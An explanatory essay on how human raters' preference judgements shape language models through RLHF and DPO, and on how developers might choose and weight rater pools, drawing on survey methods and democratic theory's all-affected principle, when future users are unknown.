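# Choosing Whose Judgements Train an AI System When Its Future Users Are Unknown

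## How raters' judgements shape a model, and what designers do not know

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text and then learn to answer people well. For much of the second stage, developers pay people called raters (also known as annotators or labellers in research papers) to record which of a model's outputs they like better, and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked.

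A developer hires and instructs raters, then trains a model on their choices before releasing it to people in other countries, trades and circumstances. The model will also affect some people who never use it but whom it writes about. The raters' choices therefore have to stand in for the judgements of a population that nobody can yet describe.

Raters' judgements usually shape a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three kinds of training that developers now apply to a model that can already continue text. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format from examples. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer method rewards the model for verifiably correct answers. Raters therefore matter most where no such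 check can settle which answer is better, such as how blunt to be with someone who is upset or how to handle a contested moral question.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Raters' judgements shape a model through a preference dataset. Each entry typically holds a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a rater preferred and a response $y^-$ that the rater rejected, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists rankings, numerical ratings and written critiques. Unlike the answers in a mathematics dataset, these labels depend on the rater's instructions and culture. Raters are also often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. When several raters judge the same pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes keeping only the majority's choice as standard practice.

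To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, designers assume that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes how often a rater picks one response over the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The formula allows for raters who choose inconsistently, especially between responses of similar quality. It cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists as one way real choices violate the model.

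The developer then trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training lowers the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset, which pushes the score of each preferred response above that of its rejected partner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Only the differences count: add 5 to every score for a given prompt and the predictions stay the same. A high score does not mean that anybody was satisfied, only that raters chose responses of that sort over the alternatives they saw.

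Last comes the language model itself, which researchers at this stage call the policy, because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy $\pi$ close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In simplified form the training maximises

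$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a tighter leash. OpenAI's researchers used this sequence for InstructGPT, a family of models built on the company's earlier GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) they describe asking raters to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at once, so that one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

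Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It starts from a piece of algebra: the policy that maximises the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turn that around, and the score of a response equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point:

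$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) lets the developer train the model on the comparisons themselves, as in ordinary supervised learning, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It doesn't change who makes the comparisons, and it still fits one implied score per response to all the raters' choices combined.

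### What a pooled dataset teaches

None of these formulas has a symbol for the rater. If raters fall into groups with different tastes and the developer pools their choices, the data follow a mixture:

$$p = \sum_g w_g \, p_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of raters in group $g$, and $p_g$ is the probability that a member of that group prefers response 1.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an opinion on a business plan. Response 1 is blunt and response 2 is encouraging. Members of group A prefer the blunt one with probability 0.9, members of group B with probability 0.2. If 80% of raters come from A and 20% from B, then

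$$p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

and the developer concludes that people like bluntness. Now let the model's users turn out to be 30% A and 70% B:

$$p = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

The ranking has reversed, although no rater made a mistake or changed their mind. A million more comparisons from the same pool would only have made the estimate of 0.76 more precise.

A reward model that fits the pool exactly scores response 1 about 1.15 points above response 2, since $\sigma(1.15) \approx 0.76$, the share of judgements favouring response 1. That gap could come from raters who each pick response 1 about three times in four, or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Bradley-Terry treats the disagreement in both cases as noise around one shared score. *MiCRo* (2025), a proposal for learning several reward functions at once, cites earlier findings that a single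 reward function systematically underfits the preferences of varied raters. It gives each group a separate Bradley-Terry model and lets the group weights vary with the prompt.

Later steps can enlarge the majority's lead. If five raters drawn at random from the pool judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, response 1 wins about 91% of the time instead of 76%. The policy update can enlarge the lead further. Under the formula behind DPO, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either response has, at the theoretical optimum, odds of $e^{1.15/\beta}$ in favour of response 1. With $\beta = 1$, this reproduces the 76%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 100,000 to 1, and group B, most of whose members wanted the encouraging answer, in effect never sees it. Real training runs may not reach the optimum, but they still push the policy towards it.

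### Four things a designer may not know

The example took for granted several facts that designers often lack.

Designers may not know whom their model will affect. A model released worldwide may reach a group that supplied no raters, and reweighting the judgements of other groups cannot recover what that group would have said. The model can also affect people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord has a chatbot draft an eviction letter. Which of these people the data are meant to represent (the target population) depends partly on whether raters are there to apply the developer's standard, to provide evidence or to have a say of their own.

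Designers may know which groups will use the system but not what share of future users each group will make up. How much this matters varies. In the example, the ranking reverses when group A's share falls below three sevenths (about 43%), so a designer who is confident that the share will stay above that threshold, or below it, needs no better estimate. The shares can also differ by topic, because questions about farming and tax come from different people.

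Designers may not know which group each rater belongs to. If they know this and the users' shares, they can correct the pool by multiplying the weight of each comparison from A by 0.375 (0.3 divided by 0.8) and each one from B by 3.5 (0.7 divided by 0.2). The pool then yields 0.41. Without knowing the raters' groups, they cannot apply these weights, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of rater types.

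Finally, designers may not know which group the current user belongs to. If 30% of users are in A and 70% are in B, the best single answer is the encouraging one, which gives 59% of users the response they would have chosen. A system that could tell the groups apart and answer each accordingly would raise this to 83%. That gain requires information about the user, which even perfect records on the raters do not provide.

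Whether group B is treated fairly is a separate question, and it can be judged by procedure, accuracy or results. The procedure is fair if B's members had a proper chance to be among the raters. The trained system is accurate if it puts B's preference near its true value of 0.2. The results are fair if B's members receive answers they would choose. A developer could recruit B's members carefully and measure their preference precisely, but still fail on results by releasing a model that is blunt with everyone.

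### InstructGPT's contractors

InstructGPT is an old system, but OpenAI was unusually open about its raters. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models had become the default by January 2022 on the company's API, the interface through which customers' software calls a model. OpenAI trained them on demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors, whom it found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

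The researchers chose the raters with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks. For legal reasons the researchers could not hire by demographic criteria, so they also asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers said they wanted a team sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But a test that rewards agreement with the researchers also tends to screen out people who see things differently from them.

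Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten held a university degree. Because fewer than half of the team responded, these figures describe it only roughly. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. However, to save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so for most pairs the dataset does not show whether another rater would have disagreed.

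*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", which names the contractors first and then the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The researchers suspected that the model hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this, but it shows how an instruction could affect users through the raters' choices. The section also names OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the raters saw. Those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so they leaned towards the company's own networks.

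The researchers claimed only that the technique could align a model to a specific reference group for a specific application, not that they had picked the right group. They thought it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. They suggested that when a text strongly affects a minority, the judgements of raters from that minority might deserve more weight. They also suggested models that could adapt to different groups, but noted that such models might still affect everyone else.

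### What developers disclose now

Outsiders know less about the raters behind recent models than about those forty people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Three items concern people who produce new training data: the source of the data, the instructions the workers receive, and the workers' pay, location and protections. These items belong to a group of twelve on data acquisition, where the average score was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and xAI, Mistral and Midjourney 0%. The group also covers web crawling and licensing, so these scores do not measure openness about raters alone.

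The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) lists "Not disclosed" under all three items for the model o3. Even a full mark would tell a reader little about how representative the workers are, because the item on working conditions requires a company to name only the countries that hold at least a quarter of its workers, and does not require it to report their age, religion, politics or first language. CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports for the 2025 edition, down from 74% a year earlier.

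A newer document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), adds little. OpenAI issued it in July 2026 for the European Union's AI Act, and its seven pages mostly cover web data, licences and copyright. Under "other sources", OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data, and that it worked with experienced professionals on material about real-world knowledge work. OpenAI does not state how many people were involved or which countries or groups they came from, and the form has no field for these details.

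Press reports give only partial information. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a repost of a Business Insider article, describes a project at the labelling firm Handshake AI that paid freelancers at least $50 an hour to create material about occupations as specific as animal husbandry and commercial flying. This kind of recruitment selects for expertise, but a pilot who is excellent at judging answers about flying may still be a poor judge of how the public wants a chatbot to talk about grief.

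### When the judge is a machine

Some labels no longer come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback as a source of preference data, along with ordinary raters, experts and automatic verifiers. Typically, the developer gives a language model two responses and a written principle, the model outputs which response fits the principle better, and the developer trains on that output as if a rater had produced it. Constitutional AI, which Lambert also covers, uses a standing list of principles, while rubrics use criteria written for a single prompt.

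If a judging model consistently applies the principle "prefer the more candid answer", it picks the blunt response in every comparison, and the 80 to 20 split among raters no longer affects the result. The result depends instead on who drafted the principle, whom they consulted and who decided how to apply it in awkward cases. Human raters may still have some influence, since the judging model may itself have been trained on human preferences.

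Companies are more open about how they want their models to behave than about their data. They scored an average of 67% on the index's four items about model behaviour, with Anthropic at 100% and OpenAI at 75%. The items cover permitted and prohibited behaviours, the desired character of responses, the default system prompt and access to the model's intermediate reasoning. A company can earn all four points without saying who wrote the rules or whom it consulted.

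## Who has a claim to be counted

Raters can stand in for the designers, tell them something they don't know, or decide on the public's behalf. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, respectively, and finds that researchers generally use them without defending or even distinguishing them. Each role calls for different people, and whether it matters that a company consulted nobody depends on which role those people would have had.

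### Three jobs for a rater

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own standard to more cases than the designers have time to read. The designers pick people likely to answer as they would and test them against gold labels, which are answers the designers wrote. They can overrule a rater who disagrees with them, because in this role disagreement is an error. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Not knowing the users changes little about who should rate, but it makes the standard harder to write, since the designers have to foresee situations they have never been in.

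In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't. If the question is whether a dose of medicine is safe, the designers need pharmacists, and agreement among the pharmacists is a good sign. If the question is whether a community would find a joke offensive, they need people who can judge that community's reactions or, more simply, a sample of its members. Agreement is then little indication of quality. If the community splits 60 to 40 over the joke, the raters should too, and a designer who keeps only the majority's verdict loses that finding.

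Uncertainty about users weakens evidence about a community's views the most, because any estimate of those views describes one particular population. In the earlier example of the blunt business advice, changing the population reversed the ranking. Evidence about facts is less affected. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given situation can often see harms that outsiders miss, and concludes that raters who look for harms should be diverse but need not be represented in proportion to their numbers. A designer who doesn't know whether wheelchair users will make up 1% or 5% of users can still recruit enough of them to learn where travel advice fails them.

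In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, regardless of what they know. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". A lone freelancer has no such standing. Coyne suggests that a group acquires it by being a random or representative selection of the population, provided the designers have agreed, at least tacitly, to follow its judgements. Testing these raters against gold labels or dismissing those who disagree with the rest would defeat the purpose. Not knowing the future users causes the most trouble for this role, because a group can hardly claim authority beyond the population it represents. A panel of Canadians has no evident standing to settle how a model talks to Kenyans, even if the designers drew it at random.

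### One answer, four readings

Suppose a user asks how to get through a five-day water fast, and the model replies with practical tips and a one-line warning. The developer asks 100 raters whether the answer is harmful, and 30 say yes.

If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers settle a disagreement by checking their own policy. Suppose the policy allows advice on fasting that carries a warning. Then the thirty raters who judged otherwise made mistakes, and raters who make many such mistakes lose the job.

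If the raters are giving evidence about harm itself, the developer probably chose the wrong hundred people and should have asked doctors and people who have had eating disorders. If the few such people in the pool are among the thirty, their view may outweigh that of the other seventy. A majority of laypeople is good evidence only under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cautiously invokes. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time when each person is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time when each is right 45% of the time.

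If the developer wanted to know what the community regards as harmful, the result is 30%, and the reward model should learn that figure instead of a simple "harmless" label. The figure applies to the population the raters came from. It might be much lower where many people fast for religious reasons.

Under the authority role, a vote of seventy to thirty may settle the matter, in which case the developer allows the answer even if its own staff dislike it. Another voting rule might let a large minority block the answer. Coyne leaves the choice of rule open. Majority voting is the default, but some philosophers doubt that it binds the losing side. He requires raters to stay within a reasonable meaning of "harmful", so a panel couldn't condemn the answer for a spelling mistake.

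A developer can't act on all four readings at once, because authority and extension exclude each other. Raters whom the designers picked for agreement, coached and overruled don't represent anyone else. Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind people both because juries track the truth and because jurors are drawn at random. Designers may also adopt the community's standard of harm as their own, in which case they should select raters as if gathering evidence about what the community thinks.

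Instructions often don't make clear which job raters have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so each rater had to guess whether to apply company policy, local custom or their own convictions. Coyne suspects that this guessing partly explains why researchers often find low agreement among raters. Different wording would help. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" is extending that policy, one asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is giving evidence, and one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" is making a decision.

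### Everyone whom a decision affects

Designers who want raters to hold authority, or to report a community's views, have to say which population the raters represent. Political theorists face a version of this question, called the boundary problem, when they try to define "the people" who rule themselves in a democracy. A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote.

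One leading answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to Roman law and note that many scholars credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences, including a Latin American friend's half-serious claim to take part in US elections. Dahl had governments in mind, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to other bodies, including companies.

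The principle that the people affected by a decision should make it is circular, however, because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a developer can afford to hire raters for only one improvement, either better answers in Swahili or better tax advice for British freelancers. The decision changes things for Swahili speakers if the developer picks the first, and for the freelancers if it picks the second. The two groups would decide differently, and nobody can tell which of them should decide until the decision has been made.

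The philosopher Robert Goodin set out this problem in a 2007 article, which *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) reconstructs and criticises. Goodin's solution is to count everyone whom any of the options could possibly affect. Both groups then get a say, which seems right. But the same money could also have paid for better answers in Tamil, and somebody left that option off the list. Tamil speakers have an interest in what goes on the list, as does everyone else whom some possible option might affect, so the group of claimants keeps growing. Goodin accepts this conclusion and thinks that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere". He concedes that this isn't feasible and suggests looking for the arrangements that come closest.

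### Attempts to draw a smaller circle

Lagerspetz replies that people took up the principle to find out where to draw a line, and that Goodin's reading leaves them without one. Getting "as close as possible" to asking everyone doesn't restore the line. If the whole world can't decide, the largest available group isn't necessarily the right substitute, because the reasons against asking everyone may also count against asking that group. A developer choosing between 1,000 raters from forty countries and 200 from the two countries where its model will launch couldn't settle the choice by comparing the number of raters.

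Goodin also held that counting too many people does no harm, because people with no stake vote at random and their votes cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with a million unaffected people voting as well. If the million vote at random, one side typically leads by about 1,000 votes among them, so the affected thousand would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. Lagerspetz also doubts that the million would vote at random, since people vote out of prejudice, error or disapproval of their neighbours. If the million split 50.1% to 49.9% against the affected thousand, their 2,000-vote margin is enough to outvote the thousand. The same worry applies to rating, where a developer pays people to answer even if they have no stake.

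Some defenders narrow the principle. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to effects on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That would plausibly cover a jobseeker whose application a model ranks, but not someone who dislikes its jokes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that a complete version must also specify whether people have to be actually, probably or possibly affected. Designers who don't know who their users will be often can't estimate the probabilities needed to apply "probably", though it looks like a sensible compromise.

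A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people under an authority's rule. The early feminist Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that women, who had the right to mount the scaffold, should also have the right to enter the legislature. For chatbots, this principle would make the list of claimants much shorter, because a chatbot's answers don't bind anyone. The clearest exceptions are cases where an institution turns a model's output into a ruling, as a benefits office might. Many people would find the principle too narrow, since the tenant with the chatbot-drafted eviction letter is subject to housing law, not to the chatbot, and so would have no claim to a say in how the developer trains it.

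The rival principle does not reliably produce small groups either. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting their currency, so this principle would also give votes to people across borders. Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the state should mark the limits of the deciding group. That gives little guidance to a private company whose single model serves people in a hundred states.

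Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, thinks it is a mistake to look for one general rule. A rejected suitor has a great deal at stake in whom someone marries but gets no vote, and pupils don't set the exam even though they are under their teacher's authority. She separates who decides from how that person should decide. People affected by a decision can often expect the decider to consider their interests even when they have no right to a say. Fung and Gray describe intermediate forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty for the decider to review the effects on others.

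Valentini's distinction is more useful to a developer than either principle. A developer can owe tenants attention, for instance by writing a rule about threatening letters and checking it with tenants' advisers, without owing every tenant a share of the ratings. It can also reduce the number of people with a claim by narrowing what it asks raters to decide. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists can't settle who decides without also settling where the decisions apply and which issues they cover. Choosing members for a panel that decides how a model discusses elections in one country is far easier than choosing members for a panel that decides everything. But nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so participation has limits that this kind of narrowing can't remove.

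### What comes before "society's values"

A designer might hope to avoid all this by building a system that learns what society as a whole values. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society has no single set of values to learn. What the system learns depends on three choices:

- standing, or whose values count;
- measurement, or how to find out what each of those people values;
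- aggregation, or how to combine the results.

The designers can't leave these choices to the system, because it would need some answer before it could consult anybody. Baum compares this to how women first got the vote in the United States and elsewhere, through a vote among men.

If a driverless car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, people outside the car have no standing, although they have to live with the pollution. In one study, the way a driverless car was programmed changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Even if the designers count only passengers, they have to choose how to learn from them. Some passengers drive fast but believe that people should slow down, so a car that copied their driving would learn the opposite lesson from one that used a questionnaire. The designers also have to combine the passengers' answers, and the group may have no favourite. If one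 person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Whether the designers count people or contributions also matters. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Preference datasets can have a milder form of the same fault, because a rater who labels 5,000 pairs has fifty times the weight of one who labels 100 unless the designers correct for it.

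Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's combined values to bias AI systems. For example, a company that wanted a blunt chatbot could recruit raters where people like bluntness and then truthfully report that it had followed its raters. Baum concludes that consulting society doesn't excuse designers from making ethical decisions, though he allows that it can reduce how far they impose their own views. On a matter like bluntness, the reduction might be large.

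### People the model talks about

Baum's car also shows that counting only users leaves out other people the system affects. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a new neighbour, and one response repeats an old accusation that a court rejected while the other leaves it out. A rater who has to pick the more helpful response may well put themselves in the asker's place and choose the fuller one. The neighbour, who may never have used a chatbot, is then harmed. Recruiting raters who exactly match the user base wouldn't fix this, because neither the pool of raters nor the question they answer takes account of the neighbour's interests.

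The developer's approach should depend on the role it has given its raters. If that role is extension, the developer writes a rule about unproven accusations and has raters apply it. If it is evidence, the developer recruits people who have been the subject of false claims and asks them what such an answer can lead to. If it is authority, the developer can't ask everyone the model might describe, but it can draw its panel from the general public instead of from its customers, since an answer could be about anyone. It can also ask panel members to judge without knowing whether they would be the asker or the neighbour, which philosophers call a veil of ignorance.

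Non-users can be counted without counting every opinion they hold. Lagerspetz notes that anyone who applies the all-affected principle needs a notion of harm that excludes "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at what his neighbours may do in their own bedrooms. By that test, the neighbour in the accusation case has a claim, but a stranger who dislikes other people asking chatbots about sex does not. Other cases are less clear. A parent who objects to chatbots giving dieting tips to teenagers may be meddling in other families' affairs, or may be worried about what her own daughter will hear at school. Somebody has to decide which, and that is another decision about who has standing.

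### People who cannot rate

A four-year-old can be affected by a talking toy or by a bedtime story that a parent asked a chatbot to write, but can't compare two responses and record a considered preference. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats competence as a separate boundary problem, so a person can be affected and still not qualify. Baum estimates that under-15s make up about a quarter of the world's population. He thinks little may be lost by leaving them out as long as their parents have standing, though he adds that young people's views can differ from their elders', for example on gay and transgender people.

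The usual remedy is a proxy, someone who answers for a person who is unavailable. Proxies fit the evidence role quite well, since parents, nursery teachers and paediatricians know something about what frightens or misleads small children, and a developer can check some of their reports by watching children use the product. Proxies are poorly suited to the authority role. Lagerspetz argues that representation counts as participation only when the people represented can authorise their representatives, which a small child can't do, though he allows that such arrangements might lead to better decisions.

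A developer that uses proxies also has to change the question from "Which response do you prefer?" to something like "Which response would be better for a four-year-old to hear?" It has to interpret the answers differently too. If 40% of parents object to a story about a dead pet, that may only mean that parents disagree about death, not that the story would upset 40% of children.

People not yet born raise the same difficulty more sharply, because nobody can observe them at all. Baum argues that future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and that an AI system is likely to neglect them unless its designers give them standing at the outset. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that present decisions can affect people several generations away, and concludes that leaving them out doesn't breach the all affected principle. This disagreement matters little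 for a chatbot that its developer will replace in a year or two.

### Whether developers may use their own values

The simplest answer is that the developer may decide how the model talks because it built it, and Coyne takes this view seriously. A company has a reputation to protect and perhaps a free-speech interest in what its product says. If it makes the decisions itself, the public also knows whom to blame, whereas a company that defers to raters can pass some of the responsibility to them. Valentini's approach also supports the developer in some cases, much as it supports letting lecturers set exam questions without a public vote because this usually produces better exams.

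The reply from legitimacy is that a few people are making decisions that greatly affect others who had no part in them. Coyne thinks the extension role risks elitism and paternalism, and that the case for a representative body gets stronger as a decision's impact grows. Ownership looks weakest as a defence where the people affected never chose the product. Unlike a customer who dislikes a chatbot's manner, the tenant and the neighbour can't switch to another one.

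Neither argument holds for every question, and Coyne advises splitting the rating work by type of question. He would mostly let the company decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral. He would consult a community about what offends it, and treat raters' judgements as evidence of whether medical advice is accurate. He would give raters the authority to decide only on political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. That example is harder than he suggests, because the question of who won has a correct answer and a representative panel might still vote for the model to refuse. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should state well-established facts will want to limit what the panel may decide, and somebody other than the panel would have to set those limits.

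The split also leaves open how much weight each set of ratings gets when they conflict, for instance when the accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne says designers can put this question to one of the three roles as well. But the designers have to pick the role, so they still control the decision indirectly, much as Baum said they would.

A developer may also claim to defer to raters more than it does. Coyne warns against advertising raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping control over the results, because this makes the company look less responsible for harm than it is. His own account of authority allows the same problem, because it depends on the company's consent. He compares a panel of raters to the independent agencies that governments set up, but a government often has to change a law in public to overrule one, while a company can discard ratings that no outsider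 has seen.

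## Drawing a pool of raters without a known target population

After a developer has decided what its raters are for and whom they should represent, it still has to find them. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and recommend that developers use survey research methods. Citing a review of published models, they add that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

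### Steps borrowed from surveys

Suppose a developer wants its raters to represent a target population, the adults of Kenya. It has no list of all Kenyan adults, so it recruits from a narrower source, such as the people registered with an online labelling platform. Survey researchers call this source the sampling frame, and anyone missing from it has no chance of becoming a rater. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting through several channels to reach groups that a single one would miss.

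The developer then sets quotas, which limit how many people come from each category, for instance between 490 and 510 women in a pool of 1,000. Quotas help only if the categories are related to how people judge responses. The developer draws people at random within the quotas, because taking whoever replies first, though easier, would favour people who are online all day.

Some groups will still be too small or too large, so the developer reweights the ratings, as in the earlier business advice example. Survey researchers call this poststratification, and it is one reason Xu and colleagues want developers to record who their raters are.

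Reweighting can't correct for raters who are unusual for their group. If the only Kenyans over 65 on the platform are retired software engineers, giving them more weight makes the pool older without making it much more representative of older Kenyans.

A developer that doesn't know who will use its system will struggle to choose a target population and to set quotas and weights, which depend on each group's share of that population. It can still draw raters at random, but it has to pick a population to stand in for the future users it can't describe.

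### Current users, a nation or the world

Current users are the easiest stand-in for future users, because the developer can already reach them and see what they ask. But they are the people the product already suits. If a chatbot answers badly in Swahili, Swahili speakers stop using it, and a pool drawn from next year's users will contain fewer of them. The developer's usage figures would then make demand for better Swahili look low. A pool of current users also leaves out everyone who is affected by the model but doesn't use it.

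There is some evidence that volunteers from the existing user base rate models differently from a wider pool. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. They then applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a website whose visitors compare models, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's raters than with the website's visitors. The PRISM conversations were also more often about values and controversies, which may partly explain the difference.

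A national population usually has a census, which supplies the shares for quotas and weights. A developer launching in one country might reasonably start with that country's population. Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when part of a nation chooses for the rest. They repeatedly drew small groups from their US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others in the sample. Groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample mostly chose better than groups of 10 or 20, and better than groups of 100 men.

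Groups of 100 white participants, however, seemed to choose slightly better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups did, but the models they chose suited non-white participants less well. A developer that looked only at the national average would have preferred the white pool. No pool could have chosen a model that everyone preferred, because even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the options (at most four).

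The world's population leaves out the fewest people, and it is perhaps the most natural stand-in for the users of a model that anyone can download. It is also the hardest to recruit. Kirk and colleagues recruited through the research platform Prolific and found that even its workers outside the UK and US were concentrated in Europe and North America. A developer also has to decide whether to weight countries equally or people equally. Suppose it recruits 200 raters each from India, the United States, Brazil, France and Italy. India has about two thirds of the five countries' combined population, so counting each person equally means giving each Indian rater far more weight than each Italian rater.

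A pool that is too narrow leaves out some groups, and no later correction can supply their judgements, whereas with a pool that is too wide, the developer has paid for ratings it may have to weight down. This difference favours a wide pool with good records when raters are giving evidence. The argument is weaker when raters have authority to decide how the model behaves, since a worldwide pool has no obvious standing to settle how a model should discuss one country's elections.

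### What a wrong guess costs

When some raters count for more than others, the average of their judgements gets noisier, as if the developer had hired fewer people. If rater $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the raters judge independently and vary equally within each group, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

people. Survey statisticians call this the effective sample size.

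Suppose a developer expected 90% of its users to come from group A and 10% from group B, and hired 900 and 100 raters to match. The users turn out to be half and half. Each rater from A now gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each rater from B a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000^2}{2778} \approx 360.$$

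The developer paid for 1,000 people but has the precision of 360. If it had hired 500 from each group and then found that users were 90% A and 10% B, the weights would have been 1.8 and 0.2, their squares would have added up to 1,640 across the pool, and the pool would have had the precision of 610 people. On a question that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people, 4 with 610 and 5 with 360.

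With two groups, the calculation reduces to a formula that shows where the loss comes from. If group B makes up a share $b$ of the $n$ raters and a share $W$ of the users, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \dfrac{(W-b)^2}{b(1-b)}}.$$

Both pools were wrong by 40 percentage points, so $(W-b)^2$ is 0.16 for each. The lopsided pool loses more because its $b(1-b)$ is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the even pool.

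An even split is also the safest choice for a developer that knows the groups but has no idea of their shares. Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the numbers of raters, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of judgements within each group. The variance of the weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{W_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{W_B^2}{n_B}\right), \qquad W_A + W_B = 1.$$

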